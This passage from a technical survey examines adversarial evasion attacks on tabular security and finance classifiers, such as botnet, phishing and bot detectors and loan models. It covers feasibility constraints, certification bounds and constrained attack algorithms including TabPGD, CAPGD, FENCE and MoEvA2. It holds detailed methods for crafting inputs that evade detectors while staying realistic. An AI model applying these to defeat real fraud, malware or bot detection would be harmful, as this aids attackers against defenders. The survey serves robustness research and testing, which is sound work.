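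The second assumption is stronger than necessary for an attack to exist, since one successful $\delta$ with a matching object would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require a matching object for every $\delta$ because an attacker may not know which transformation leads to a particular vector. Digital images meet this condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently.

Their proof restates the condition as the ability to change any single feature by any amount without changing the others. This restatement is too strong for data with relational constraints. The average in (2000, 10, 200) can't rise to 220 while the total and the number of connections stay the same. The condition in the theorem itself could still hold, because the attacker can reach (2200, 10, 220) by sending 20 more bytes over each connection.

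A corollary is that attackers who have this control over only some of the features can restrict the search to those features and know that a real object matches whatever they find. The early PDF attack by Biggio and colleagues, which only added keywords, roughly fits this description.

Theorem 1 requires the constraint set to include everything the attacker can build, and Theorem 2 requires it to include nothing else.

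### Could a system discard impossible inputs?

Sheatsley and colleagues also argue that attacks should respect constraints because violations are easy to detect. A record with TCP flags on a UDP flow could not occur innocently, so a vigilant system could discard it as "manifestly adversarial", and the attack would pose no risk.

According to the first argument, an impossible vector never arrives. The discard argument concerns what would happen if one did. It matters mainly where the first argument fails, because a check has nothing to catch when the feature mapping guarantees the rules. It also depends on the defender, since an impossible input is harmless only if someone runs the check.

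Web bot detection shows what can happen when the check is missing or partial. A browser fingerprint combines the device type, screen resolution, time zone and dozens of other attributes that a website can request from a visitor's browser. An operator who controls the browser can set these attributes to any value. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues set up a website with two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD, and bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic. Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests, all from bots. DataDome caught 55.44% of them and BotD caught 47.07%.

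Many of the fingerprints were impossible. Real iPhones have 12 screen resolutions, but requests claiming to come from iPhones reported 83. Of the ten resolutions most likely to get such a request past DataDome, nine do not exist on any iPhone. Commercial detectors already look for some inconsistencies, but the study shows that they often missed bots that reported impossible values. It does not establish that these values helped the bots evade detection, and the bots did not necessarily use gradient attacks.

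Venugopalan and colleagues then added rules against impossible pairs of attributes within a request. These relational constraints raised the share of bots caught to 76.04% for DataDome and 70.33% for BotD. Rules that compared several requests from the same device or address added less than one percentage point. Together, the rules stopped 48% of the requests that had evaded DataDome and 45% of those that had evaded BotD. The gain was almost as large when the team derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the other 20%.

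The check also flagged honest visitors. On a version of the site shared only with students, it wrongly flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests, probably because some students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. It also flagged every test request from Tor, a privacy-protecting browser, because the browser's reported time zone did not match the location of its internet address. A site that discards every input that looks impossible therefore turns away some real people. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing such visitors a CAPTCHA (a puzzle to tell humans from bots) instead of blocking them.

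Checking these rules forces an attacker to make all of a bot's false attributes agree with each other, but a bot that meets this requirement still passes.

### When attackers supply the features themselves

The first argument assumes that a correct program computes the features from an object and that the attacker cannot interfere with this computation. This assumption fails to different degrees in different systems, but some constraints still apply in each case.

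The mildest case is a faulty feature extractor. Its possible outputs depend on its code, which may differ from its documentation. Suppose that 2,000 bytes travel over three connections and the monitor rounds the average to 667. Three times 667 is 2,001, so a strict version of the flow rule would reject a genuine record. More seriously, if a bug made a phishing detector's extractor count certain malformed links as both empty and external, an attacker could write a page on which the two shares added up to more than 100%. The argument still applies to such an extractor, as long as the constraints describe what the code does. The attacker still needs a working page and must still satisfy any rule that the code enforces.

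Self-reported data weakens the argument further. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, dismisses perturbations that violate constraints because they correspond to invalid financial records. But people can sometimes submit invalid records. An applicant can type an age of 25 and 30 years of employment into a loan form, and the model will receive both if nobody compares the two fields.

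In this case the attacker produces a loan application form, which need not match the applicant's real circumstances. The model still receives only values that the form accepts, but these can include combinations that no real applicant could have. Menus and number fields enforce the structural constraints. Relational constraints hold where the lender computes one of the values, such as the instalment, or checks several against each other. The applicant cannot control features that the lender obtains from someone else, such as a credit agency. Every other relation depends on the applicant's honesty or on a later check of documents.

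Some services accept feature vectors directly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied commercial services that host a model and answer queries about it. They distinguish indirect queries, where the service extracts the features, from direct queries, where the client extracts them and sends the resulting vector. With direct queries, the client can send a vector that matches no object.

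The service's input format can still impose structural constraints. In 2016, Amazon's service took the name of a category and did the one-hot encoding itself, so a client could not activate two categories at once. It also sorted numbers into ranges and gave the model one binary input per range. But when a client omitted a feature, the service set all of that feature's inputs to zero, a pattern that AURORA rejects as invalid. A relation between two columns constrains a client only if the service checks it or computes one of the columns.

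Tramèr and colleagues used queries of this kind to copy models rather than evade them. They point out that a query with only one feature filled in gives an equation with one unknown, which makes a linear model easy to reconstruct. With 1,485 queries, costing $0.15, they copied a model trained on census records, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input. A record with a single attribute describes no real person, but the service's answer to it still reveals part of the model.

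An attacker who invents a vector and privately sees it mislabeled has deceived nobody, because a wrong label does no harm until someone acts on it. Evasion requires a vector that represents something the attacker wants accepted, such as a loan application or a payment, and this limits which vectors are useful.

The most direct challenge to Pierazzi and colleagues concerns attackers who break into the detector. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, argue that the difficulty of turning a vector back into an object is "irrelevant" to an attacker who can write to the detector's internal data. They distinguish three places where an attacker could interfere with a phishing detector:

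- On the web page itself, every rule of the feature mapping applies. Some features may also be out of reach, such as those that come from the logs of the internet's address directory.
- During preprocessing, the attacker can change a recorded address length from 40 characters to 20 without touching the address. The altered vector must still pass the detector's integrity checks, so the constraints that those checks cover continue to bind.
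- After the checks, just before the vector reaches the model, the attacker can write anything, including an address length of 0. No structural or relational constraint applies any longer.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier feature-space attacks are realistic if one assumes a more capable attacker and accepts that the attacks take more resources. Their example is a phisher who has taken over a device on which the detector runs. In their experiments, changing both the phishing page and the detector's internal features could reduce a detection rate from 0.95 to 0.

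The reply is correct, but it describes an unusual situation. Such an attacker can write feature vectors, so the first premise is false. But an intruder who can overwrite the features on a device can probably also overwrite the verdict or switch the detector off, and neither requires an adversarial example. Yuan and colleagues do not count changes to the verdict as attacks on machine learning, because such changes do not involve the model. They also expect most phishers to stay outside the detector. Phishing is cheap and most attempts fail, so few phishers would pay for a break-in when they can edit their own page.

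## Does ignoring the constraints overstate or understate the risk?

A test that ignores the constraints can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if the tester counts impossible inputs as successful attacks. It may understate the risk if the tester discards those inputs and reports that no feasible attack exists, because the attack algorithm may have stopped at an impossible input without trying any feasible ones. A defender who wants a guarantee still has a good reason to ignore the constraints, because a model that withstands every change within a budget also withstands every feasible one.

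### The set-inclusion bound

Let $B$ be the set of all feature vectors within the budget of an original input, and let $F$ be the set of feasible vectors. The vectors that are both feasible and within the budget, $B \cap F$, form a subset of $B$. Suppose that a detector gives every vector a score $s(x)$ and flags the vector when the score is positive, so an attacker wants the lowest score available. Then

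$$\min_{x \in B} s(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in B \cap F} s(x)$$

Removing the constraints cannot leave the attacker worse off, because an attacker who can choose any vector in $B$ can still choose the best feasible one.

If the left side is positive, the right side is positive too. A defender who proves that the detector flags every vector in $B$ has therefore also proved that it flags every feasible one, without having to write down the feasibility rules. Such a proof is called a certificate. A negative left side shows that some vector in $B$ evades the detector, but that vector may be infeasible, so the right side may still be positive.

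Work on certification uses the same reasoning for other purposes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare budgets. A smaller budget gives the attacker a subset of the options, so the guaranteed worst case can only improve. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies it to features that an analyst holds at their original values. Fixing another feature shrinks the region to check, just as declaring it immutable would.

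This bound is the strongest theoretical case against requiring constraints. Rules take expert time to write, and a wrong rule, such as a learned one that forbids DNS over TCP, can hide a real attack. A certificate over all of $B$ cannot fail this way because it does not depend on any rule.

### How loose the bound can be

The flow record from the earlier sections, in which total bytes $a$ must equal connections $b$ times average bytes $c$, shows what the bound can cost. Suppose that an invented botnet detector computes

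$$s = 3\,\frac{a}{2000} - 2\,\frac{b}{10} - 0.75\,\frac{c}{200}$$

and flags the record when $s$ is positive. The original record, (2000, 10, 200), scores 3 − 2 − 0.75 = 0.25. A budget of 10% lets each value move by up to 10% of its original value. The attacker controls the bot and can make it send smaller messages, for instance by compressing them.

| Record | Largest change | Possible | Score | Flagged |
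|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2000, 10, 200) | none | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| (1800, 11, 220) | 10% | no | −0.325 | no |
| (1800, 10, 180) | 10% | yes | 0.025 | yes |
| (1600, 12, 240) | 20% | no | −0.9 | no |
| (1600, 10, 160) | 20% | yes | −0.2 | no |
| (1000, 10, 100) | 50% | yes | −0.875 | no |

An unconstrained attack with a 10% budget lowers $a$ and raises $b$ and $c$ as far as the budget allows. This produces the impossible record (1800, 11, 220), which scores −0.325 and evades the detector.

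No possible record within the 10% budget evades the detector. The number of connections must be 9, 10 or 11. In each case, a smaller average lowers the score, because the total falls with it and has a larger weight in the score. With 10 or 11 connections, the average can fall to 180, which gives scores of 0.025 and 0.095 respectively. With 9, the average must stay at 200 or more to keep the total within budget, so the score is at least 0.15. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.025, which the detector still catches, so a test that counts the impossible record as a success overstates the risk.

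Some attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds instead of the worst change within a fixed budget. The smallest unconstrained change is never larger than the smallest feasible one, because every feasible change is also available to an unconstrained attack. In this example, the unconstrained attack succeeds once the budget exceeds 4.3%, while a feasible attack needs more than 11.1%. A certificate that ignores the constraints therefore cannot guarantee safety beyond 4.3%, although the detector is safe from feasible attacks up to 11.1%.

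Enforcing the structural constraints alone closes part of the gap. With a budget below 10%, the only whole number of connections the attacker can use is 10, so a certifier that enforces whole numbers can hold $b$ fixed, and the certificate reaches 6.7%. Enforcing the relational constraint closes the rest, because it prevents the attacker from lowering the total while raising both numbers that determine it.

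### What happens when testers discard impossible results

With a 20% budget, the unconstrained attack produces (1600, 12, 240), which scores −0.9. This record is impossible, since 12 connections of 240 bytes carry 2,880 bytes, not 1,600. A tester who checks the rule discards it and, having no other result for this flow, reports that no feasible attack exists. In this case the test understates the risk, because (1600, 10, 160) is possible, lies within the same budget and scores −0.2.

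This doesn't contradict the bound, which compares the worst vector in $B$ with the worst feasible vector in $B$. The tester only checked whether one particular vector was feasible. An unconstrained attack ignores feasibility, so it may return an impossible vector with a score of −0.9 even when $B$ also contains a feasible one with a score of −0.2.

Suppose the tester runs a perfect unconstrained attack on many flows. The share of flows on which it succeeds is at least the true feasible success rate, by the set-inclusion bound. After the tester discards impossible results, the remaining share is at most the true rate, because every remaining result is a feasible attack, but flows whose results were discarded may also have one. The true rate lies between these two figures, which may be far apart.

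An attack such as PGD can miss successful changes, so its success rate can understate the risk even though it ignores the constraints. In the loan experiment of Simonetto and colleagues, PGD fooled the network on 22.2% of requests, while a search designed to respect the constraints found feasible successes on 97.48%. An unconstrained attacker could also have used all of those feasible changes, so PGD must have missed a successful change on at least 75% of the requests, and its 22.2% greatly understated the risk.

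The effect of turning an attack's output into a real object also depends on how close the attack comes to the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish maximum-confidence attacks, which push the score as far as possible, from low-confidence attacks, which stop once they cross the decision boundary. Applying the constraints on real objects after a maximum-confidence attack can only reduce the attacker's margin or leave it unchanged, but applying them after a low-confidence attack may increase it. The feature-space result of a low-confidence attack is therefore not a bound on the real one.

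Testers can also exclude infeasible rows when they calculate accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports accuracy under attack only for the rows that satisfy the constraints after each stage of the attack. Suppose an attack on 100 rows ends with 20 feasible rows, 15 of which fool the model. Accuracy on the feasible rows is 25%, which suggests a very weak model, but the feasible success rate over all 100 rows is only 15%. Neither figure shows whether the other 80 rows have feasible attacks that the method failed to find.

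### Feasible changes outside the budget

The record (1000, 10, 100) satisfies the flow rule and scores −0.875, so it evades the detector easily. It lies outside both budgets because the total and the average have each fallen by half. A flawless search within 10% would correctly find no feasible attack, and a certificate for that budget would be valid, but the bot could still send this traffic.

A budget can also exclude modest edits. If the attacker reduces both the number of connections and the average message size by 10%, the record becomes (1620, 9, 180). This record is possible and scores −0.045, so the detector misses it. The 10% budget still excludes it because the total, which the attacker does not set directly, falls by 19%. A derived feature can change by more than any of the quantities that determine it, and a budget with the same percentage limit for every feature does not allow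 for this.

Limiting changes to an image to a small budget keeps its label correct, but botnet traffic remains botnet traffic however much its byte count changes. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* that attacks with the same purpose can have very different flow statistics. They trained a detector of denial-of-service attacks to resist changes of up to 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and verified that it was robust around each input. On traffic from another dataset, its F1 score was only 0.58. The low score reflects ordinary variation between networks, not deliberate evasion. The guarantee for small changes around known flows did not extend to other flows of the same kinds.

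Pierazzi and colleagues found a similar problem with malicious Android apps. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that records which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Earlier researchers had judged Sec-SVM by how many features an attacker had to change. One earlier Android attack allowed at most 20 changed features, whereas evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 on average. But an attacker can add many features at once by inserting a block of code from a harmless app. Pierazzi and colleagues produced an evasive version of every detected app that their code-editing tools could process without errors. The insertion usually took less than 100 seconds. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in overall statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that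 counting changed features "overestimates" Sec-SVM's robustness.

In their study of adversarial hardening, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far attacks move an input. They divided the distance from the original to the altered input by the distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the target class. On Windows malware, the realistic attacks moved inputs considerably further by this measure than the unrealistic ones. A distance budget chosen for the unrealistic attacks could therefore exclude much of what a real attacker would do.

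Enlarging the budget covers more feasible changes but makes the unconstrained bound looser. With a 50% budget in the flow example, the lowest unconstrained score is −2.625, at (1000, 15, 300), a record whose total should be 4,500. A detector would need a very large margin to pass such a test. To cover large changes without covering absurd ones, a defender has to rely partly on the constraints to exclude the absurd changes, as the budget does for images.

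### Do certificates for tabular models use constraints?

Recent certificates often restrict which features can change and respect each feature's type, but they seldom enforce relational constraints. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), for example, limits the attacker only by the size of the change. Delattre and colleagues certify models that take both categorical and numerical inputs, and they test the method on a tabular task. They set separate budgets for changes to categories and numbers, but no rule ties a category to a number.

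Part of the reason is that verification tools were developed around box-shaped input regions. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that the input region is often an L∞ box. Its method cuts pieces off the box with linear constraints, but the verifier derives these from its own calculations about the network to speed up the proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this annual competition between verification tools first offered a specification format with linear arithmetic constraints in 2026. That year's benchmarks include a malware classifier but no detector of intrusions, fraud or phishing. In a benchmark on electricity grids, the verifiers check whether a network's predictions obey physical constraints, but the changes to the network's inputs do not exactly match physical laws.

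The competition's organisers also met the set-inclusion problem when they checked counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted altered inputs that fell slightly outside the specified region, to allow for rounding. This tolerance enlarged the region, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "violation" just outside the original region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, inputs have had to satisfy their specification exactly. This matters for equations like $a = b \times c$, because any tolerance turns a surface with no volume into a region with volume.

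*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents a tool that lets an analyst use constraints to describe the inputs of interest, then searches those inputs for violations. Exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the tool returns upper and lower bounds if it runs out of time.

A certificate for network traffic by Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, shows both the appeal of the set-inclusion bound and a way to lose it. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half, it cannot change within the radius

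$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Li uses 200 noisy copies. If all of them receive the same label, the statistical lower bound on $p$ is 0.966, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius is about 0.46. If the lower bound on $p$ is no more than one half, the classifier abstains.

Standard smoothing adds noise to every feature, including those a remote attacker cannot set, and in Li's tests this made the model abstain on up to 68% of inputs. Restricting the noise to features the attacker directly controls cut abstention from 68% to 8% on one dataset, but most of that improvement came from matching the noise in training to the noise in certification. Compared with a standard smoother trained on matching noise, restricting the noise raised the share of correct, certified answers by only 4 to 19 percentage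 points on the same dataset. Adding noise to a random set of features of the same size did almost as well, so the tests give little evidence that the gain came from matching the attacker's abilities.

Li adds noise to each controllable feature independently, ignoring relations such as the one between an average and a standard deviation. Li explains that the certificate remains sound but may be conservative, because the noisy region contains every feasible combination of those features along with many impossible ones. This argument does not cover relations between those features and the ones Li holds fixed. The fixed features include aggregates that an attacker controls only indirectly, such as flow rates, which generally change when packet counts change. In the flow example, a certificate that allowed changes to total bytes and connections but held the average at 200 would not cover (1600,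 10, 160). The certified region then no longer contains everything the attacker can do, so the set-inclusion bound does not apply.

Flood and colleagues come closer to certifying under the rules of the domain. They use logic to describe whole classes of traffic, rather than a box around each input. One specification requires the detector to flag every flow that opens with a valid TCP handshake and then has abnormal delays between packets. When the verifier returns a counterexample that could not occur, such as a flow with a negative duration, a person rewrites the specification to exclude it. Some specifications needed more than 40 rounds of this. Flood and colleagues mostly avoid arithmetic relations by using the sizes, delays, flags and directions of individual packets and leaving out strongly interdependent summaries, such as the mean size of forward packets.

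Logical alternatives take a lot of computation to verify. Allowing each of ten packets to travel in either direction creates 1,024 cases, so Flood and colleagues kept only the most common direction patterns, which reduced the checks to 16. The attack specifications they managed to verify cover 66% of the denial-of-service flows in their training data and 83% of those in their test data. The proof gives no guarantee for the remaining flows, which are real traffic and therefore feasible.

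## How can an attack be made to satisfy the constraints?

A verifier must cover every feasible record to prove a detector safe, but an attacker needs only one that evades it. PGD seldom finds one because its steps ignore the relations between features. Some researchers have changed PGD to repair each feature during the attack, add rule violations to the attack's objective, or recompute dependent features after every step. Others pass the finished record to a solver, or replace the gradient with a search over many candidates. None of these methods can guarantee a record that satisfies the rules and fools the model, because some inputs have no such record within the budget.

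### One impossible record, three repairs

In the previous section, an unconstrained attack with a 10% budget turned the flow record (2000, 10, 200) into the impossible record (1800, 11, 220). The invented botnet detector, which flags only positive scores, gave the impossible record a score of −0.325. An attacker can restore the rule $a = b \times c$ by keeping any two values and recomputing the third.

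| Recomputed value | Repaired record | Score | Flagged | Largest change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes $a$ | (2420, 11, 220) | 0.605 | yes | 21% |
| Connections $b$ | (1800, 8.18, 220) | 0.239 | yes | 18.2% |
| Average $c$ | (1800, 11, 163.6) | −0.114 | no | 18.2% |

Recomputing the total makes the attack fail. The total has the largest weight in the detector, so the repaired record scores higher than the original's 0.25. Recomputing the number of connections also fails, and it gives 8.18 connections, which no bot can open. Recomputing the average gives a record that evades the detector and matches traffic the bot could send. But the average has fallen by 18.2%, so a test with a 10% budget would reject the record.

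The outcome therefore depends on which feature the repair changes, and the rule itself does not settle that choice.

### Repairing one feature at a time: TabPGD

A violation of a structural constraint leaves no such choice, since only one feature can be at fault. Ben-Tov and colleagues build these repairs into PGD. Their algorithm, TabPGD, starts from a random row within the budget and repeats the following steps:

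1. It computes the gradient of the model's loss.
2. It moves each numerical feature by a fixed fraction of that feature's range, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
3. It rounds whole-number features.
4. For each categorical feature, it adds the new gradient to a running total for every category and selects the category with the highest total.
5. It clips every numerical feature to its legal range and to the budget.

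The loop stops when the row fools the model, or after 100 rounds in the published experiments.

Ordinary PGD moves every feature by the same amount. A step of 0.01 is noticeable for a share between 0 and 1 but negligible for an address length between 0 and 300, so TabPGD scales both the step and the budget to each feature's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the budget to 1/30 of the range, which lets that address length change by up to 10 characters. A whole-number count between 0 and 20 cannot change at all, because its budget is only two thirds of a unit. The published pseudocode clips after rounding, so the budget limits for whole-number features must be whole numbers, or clipping would undo the rounding.

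Categorical features need separate treatment because rounding would undo any small step away from a one-hot code. TabPGD therefore switches directly to another valid code. It chooses that code using a running total of all gradients so far, so a single unusual gradient is less likely to make the choice flip back and forth.

TabPGD guarantees legal values and valid encodings but enforces no relations. An extension called CWL0, adapted from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, runs TabPGD, freezes the feature that contributed least to the result, and repeats this up to 30 times. This helps with relations indirectly, because an attack that changes fewer features has fewer opportunities to break a relation. Against a neural network that detects phishing pages, 0.3% of plain PGD's rows satisfied a set of relational rules mined from the data, compared with 19.4% of TabPGD's rows and 49.6% when features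 were also frozen. For one real phishing page, the complete attack changed only three features. It lengthened the address from 112 to 113 characters, removed one of its 15 digits and switched the mailto feature from 0 to 1.

### Penalising violations: C-PGD and CAPGD

C-PGD (constrained PGD), which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021, tries to satisfy relational constraints by making violations costly. It converts each rule into a penalty that equals zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. A rule of the form $g(x) \le 0$, for instance, becomes $\max(0, g(x))$. The other conversions are equally mechanical:

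| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $u \le v$ | $\max(0, u - v)$ |
| $u = v$ | the absolute difference between $u$ and $v$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | penalty of $A$ plus penalty of $B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | the smaller of the two penalties |

Suppose a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A row with a 40-month term, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of min(4, 20) + max(0, 2) = 6.

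The attack then looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta)$$

The two parts of this objective can conflict. At the impossible flow record (1800, 11, 220), the penalty is 2,420 − 1,800 = 620. Raising the total and lowering the other two values reduces the penalty, but reducing the detector's score requires the opposite changes. C-PGD follows the sign of the combined gradient, so each feature moves in the direction set by the part with the larger gradient. The objective doesn't force the penalty to reach zero, so the record stays infeasible if the penalties are too weak. If they are too strong, the attack returns to records that the detector catches.

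On loan requests, 61.7% of C-PGD's attacks satisfied the constraints and 22.0% fooled the network, but only 9.85% did both. On botnet traffic, C-PGD produced no feasible records. Simonetto and colleagues blame the 360 relational constraints, whose gradients often point in different directions. C-PGD also leaves non-convex rules out of the gradient and relies on a domain-specific repair function to make the record satisfy them after each step.

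Three years later, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected that the optimisation was more at fault than the idea of a penalty. C-PGD always starts from the original row and shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack is making progress. Their version, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have improved the objective, or when the best value has stalled. It also carries part of each step over into the next. It runs from both the original row and a random one, in case the original leads into a region where every nearby row is infeasible.

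CAPGD treats equations separately, because gradient steps rarely satisfy them exactly. After each step, it calculates the right side of the equation and assigns the result to the feature on the left. The result therefore depends on which feature is on the left. If the flow rule is written as $a = b \times c$, the repair turns the impossible record into (2420, 11, 220), which the detector flags. If the rule is written as $c = a/b$, the repair gives (1800, 11, 163.6), which evades the detector. The repair can also push a feature outside the budget. The next step then pulls the feature back inside, which may break the equation again. Since the repair only handles equations, fixing an equation can also violate another relation.

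In their 2024 experiments on four datasets and five types of neural network, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy counted every infeasible result as a correct classification. On web addresses, C-PGD lowered the accuracy of the TabTransformer network from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%. On loan requests, another network, RLN, stayed at 68.3% accuracy under C-PGD but fell to 0.2% under CAPGD. Better optimisation made a large difference on these two datasets but none on the botnet data, where all five networks kept their full accuracy. The team acknowledges that CAPGD becomes less effective as the rules increase in number or involve more features.

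### Recomputing dependent features: FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea designed FENCE, in 2019, to avoid infeasible records altogether. An expert first groups the dependent features into families and chooses one representative feature for each. The attack then works as follows:

1. It finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative along the gradient and recomputes the other members from it.
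3. If the new record exceeds the budget, the attack halves the change and tries again.
4. If the feature has no dependencies, the attack changes it alone and projects the result back into the budget.
5. The attack repeats these steps until the model changes its answer or the permitted number of steps runs out.

Each type of relation has its own update rule. For a quotient such as $c = a/b$, FENCE changes the numerator $a$, holds the denominator $b$ fixed and recomputes $c$. With a 10% budget, this rule can lower the total in the original flow record to 1,800, giving (1800, 10, 180). The invented detector still detects that record, which scores 0.025. With a 20% budget, the same rule reaches (1600, 10, 160), which scores −0.2 and evades detection. The attack satisfies the flow rule at every step, so it never produces (1800, 11, 220).

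The botnet detector summarises traffic separately for 17 ports, and FENCE treats the features of each port as a family. The attacker picks a port, adds a fixed number of connections to it and uses the gradient to set the number of packets per connection. FENCE then chooses byte counts and durations that are plausible for that many packets and updates the port's totals, minima and maxima. If the smallest connection on a port carried 100 bytes and the attacker adds one of 90, the minimum becomes 90.

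This attack evaded the detector on 99% of malicious records at an L2 distance of 16. Against the detector trained on single connections, it succeeded on every record at a distance of 2, compared with 73% for a baseline that randomly chose which features to change and by how much. The baseline's high score suggests that this second detector was easy to fool.

FENCE's results are feasible by construction if its update rules are correct. But someone has to write those rules, and Simonetto and colleagues found the published code too closely tied to botnet traffic to reuse elsewhere. Updates can also go in the wrong direction, because the algorithm uses only the representative's gradient and leaves out the effect of the features it recomputes. If the invented detector gave the average a weight of −4 instead of −0.75, lowering the total by 10% would reduce the score by 0.3, but the resulting 10%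 fall in the average would raise the score by 0.4.

An attack can also get stuck if it has to satisfy the constraints throughout its search. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* describes early experiments in which enforcing learned rules at every step confined the search to small "archipelagos" of permitted inputs. An attack that is allowed to pass through infeasible inputs can cross the gaps between them.

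### Projecting the result with a solver

The same paper therefore enforces the rules only after an ordinary attack has finished. It does this with DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland), a search algorithm for logical formulas that gives one variable a value, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

Allowing DPLL to change every feature could erase the attack, so the method lets it change only the 20% of features whose current values satisfy the fewest rules. The phishing data had ten features, so DPLL could change two of them. Within that limit, it failed to repair about 40% of the examples that PGD produced.

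PGD changes nearly every feature a little, which can break many rules at once. Another attack in the same study, CSP (constrained saliency projection), changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and DPLL could repair almost all of them.

DPLL works with discrete values, so the method first divides each continuous feature into ranges. It therefore cannot express an exact equation such as $a = b \times c$ or any dependency among values within the same range. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead use Z3, a solver that accepts numbers and arithmetic comparisons directly, and they also give it the structural constraints and the budget as conditions. Their program frees the same kind of features but looks for the smallest number that makes a repair possible, up to half of the features. Both teams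 select the features whose current values satisfy the fewest rules, but one calls them the "most constrained" and the other the "least constrained".

On the phishing detector, projection with the Z3 solver raised the share of TabPGD's rows that satisfied the mined rules from 19.4% to 88.5%. The share that fooled the model fell from 99.8% to 78.5%, because some repairs undid the attack. The feasible success rate, which requires both, rose from 19.3% to 67.0%. That rate also rose from 9.9% to 28.4% on bank-marketing data and from 16.3% to 32.5% on census data. After plain PGD, the same solver raised the rate on phishing pages only from 0.3% to 2.3%. A solver is evidently much more useful when the attack before it already respects feature types and scales.

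Simonetto and colleagues had less success with a solver in 2021. It made the botnet records feasible but harmless. When they applied it to PGD's output for loan requests, it found feasible rows within the perturbation budget for only 2.43% of the requests, and none of those rows fooled the network.

A solver's answer satisfies every rule in its input, but the solver does not take the classifier into account. With a 20% budget, the unconstrained attack on the flow record produces (1600, 12, 240). A solver that keeps the total at 1600 can return (1600, 10, 160) or (1600, 8, 200). Both satisfy the flow rule, lie within the budget and are equally far from the attack's output if distances are measured relative to the original values. The first scores −0.2 and evades the detector, while the second scores 0.05 and does not.

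### Searching for several goals at once: MoEvA2 and CAA

Alongside C-PGD, Simonetto and colleagues introduced MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that treats misclassification, distance and constraint satisfaction as separate goals. This was the method that succeeded on nearly all loan requests and all botnet records in their 2021 experiments. It works in generations:

1. It starts with many copies of the original row, which satisfies every rule.
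2. It creates new candidates by exchanging blocks of values between pairs of rows and randomly changing some features. These changes respect legal ranges and leave immutable features alone.
3. It rates every candidate by the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original row and the total penalty for broken rules.
4. It gives priority to candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three ratings, and fills any remaining places with a varied selection of the rest.

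A penalty attack adds its goals together and follows a single path. MoEvA2 can keep both a row that fools the model but breaks a rule and a feasible row that the model still detects, then combine them later. Combining rows does not always preserve feasibility. The flow records (1800, 10, 180) and (2200, 11, 200) are both feasible, but taking the total from the first and the other values from the second gives (1800, 11, 200), which is infeasible. The penalty rating then counts against that candidate.

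MoEvA2 needs only a model's output scores, not its gradients, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. Against random forests, its feasible success rate in 2021 was 41.5% on loan requests, 39.3% on Windows malware, 31.9% on web addresses and 5.4% on botnet traffic.

MoEvA2 is much slower than CAPGD, taking between 48 and 165 seconds per combination of model and dataset in the 2024 experiments, while CAPGD took between 1 and 9. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy therefore combined them in CAA (constrained adaptive attack), which runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD fails. CAA is faster than MoEvA2 alone, and it also has a higher success rate because the two attacks succeed on partly different inputs. In a comparison of three attacks, CAPGD was the only one to succeed on 477 of the original rows, and MoEvA2 was the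 only one to succeed on 953.

On loan requests, CAA reduced the RLN network's accuracy to 0.0% in 10 seconds, while MoEvA2 alone needed 50 seconds to reduce it to 0.8%. On botnet traffic, CAPGD never succeeded, so running it first, as CAA does, only added time. Against TabNet, for example, both CAA and MoEvA2 reduced accuracy to zero, but CAA took 182 seconds and MoEvA2 took 157. CAA achieved the lowest accuracy, alone or tied, in 19 of the 20 combinations.

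A model can appear robust only because the attack's search stopped early. In the standard test on botnet traffic, RLN had an accuracy of 94.0% and another network, VIME, had 40.8%. Doubling the search to 200 generations reduced both to below 40%, and 1,000 generations reduced both to zero. Two other networks, TabTransformer and STG, stayed robust throughout.

### Adaptive weights and universal perturbations

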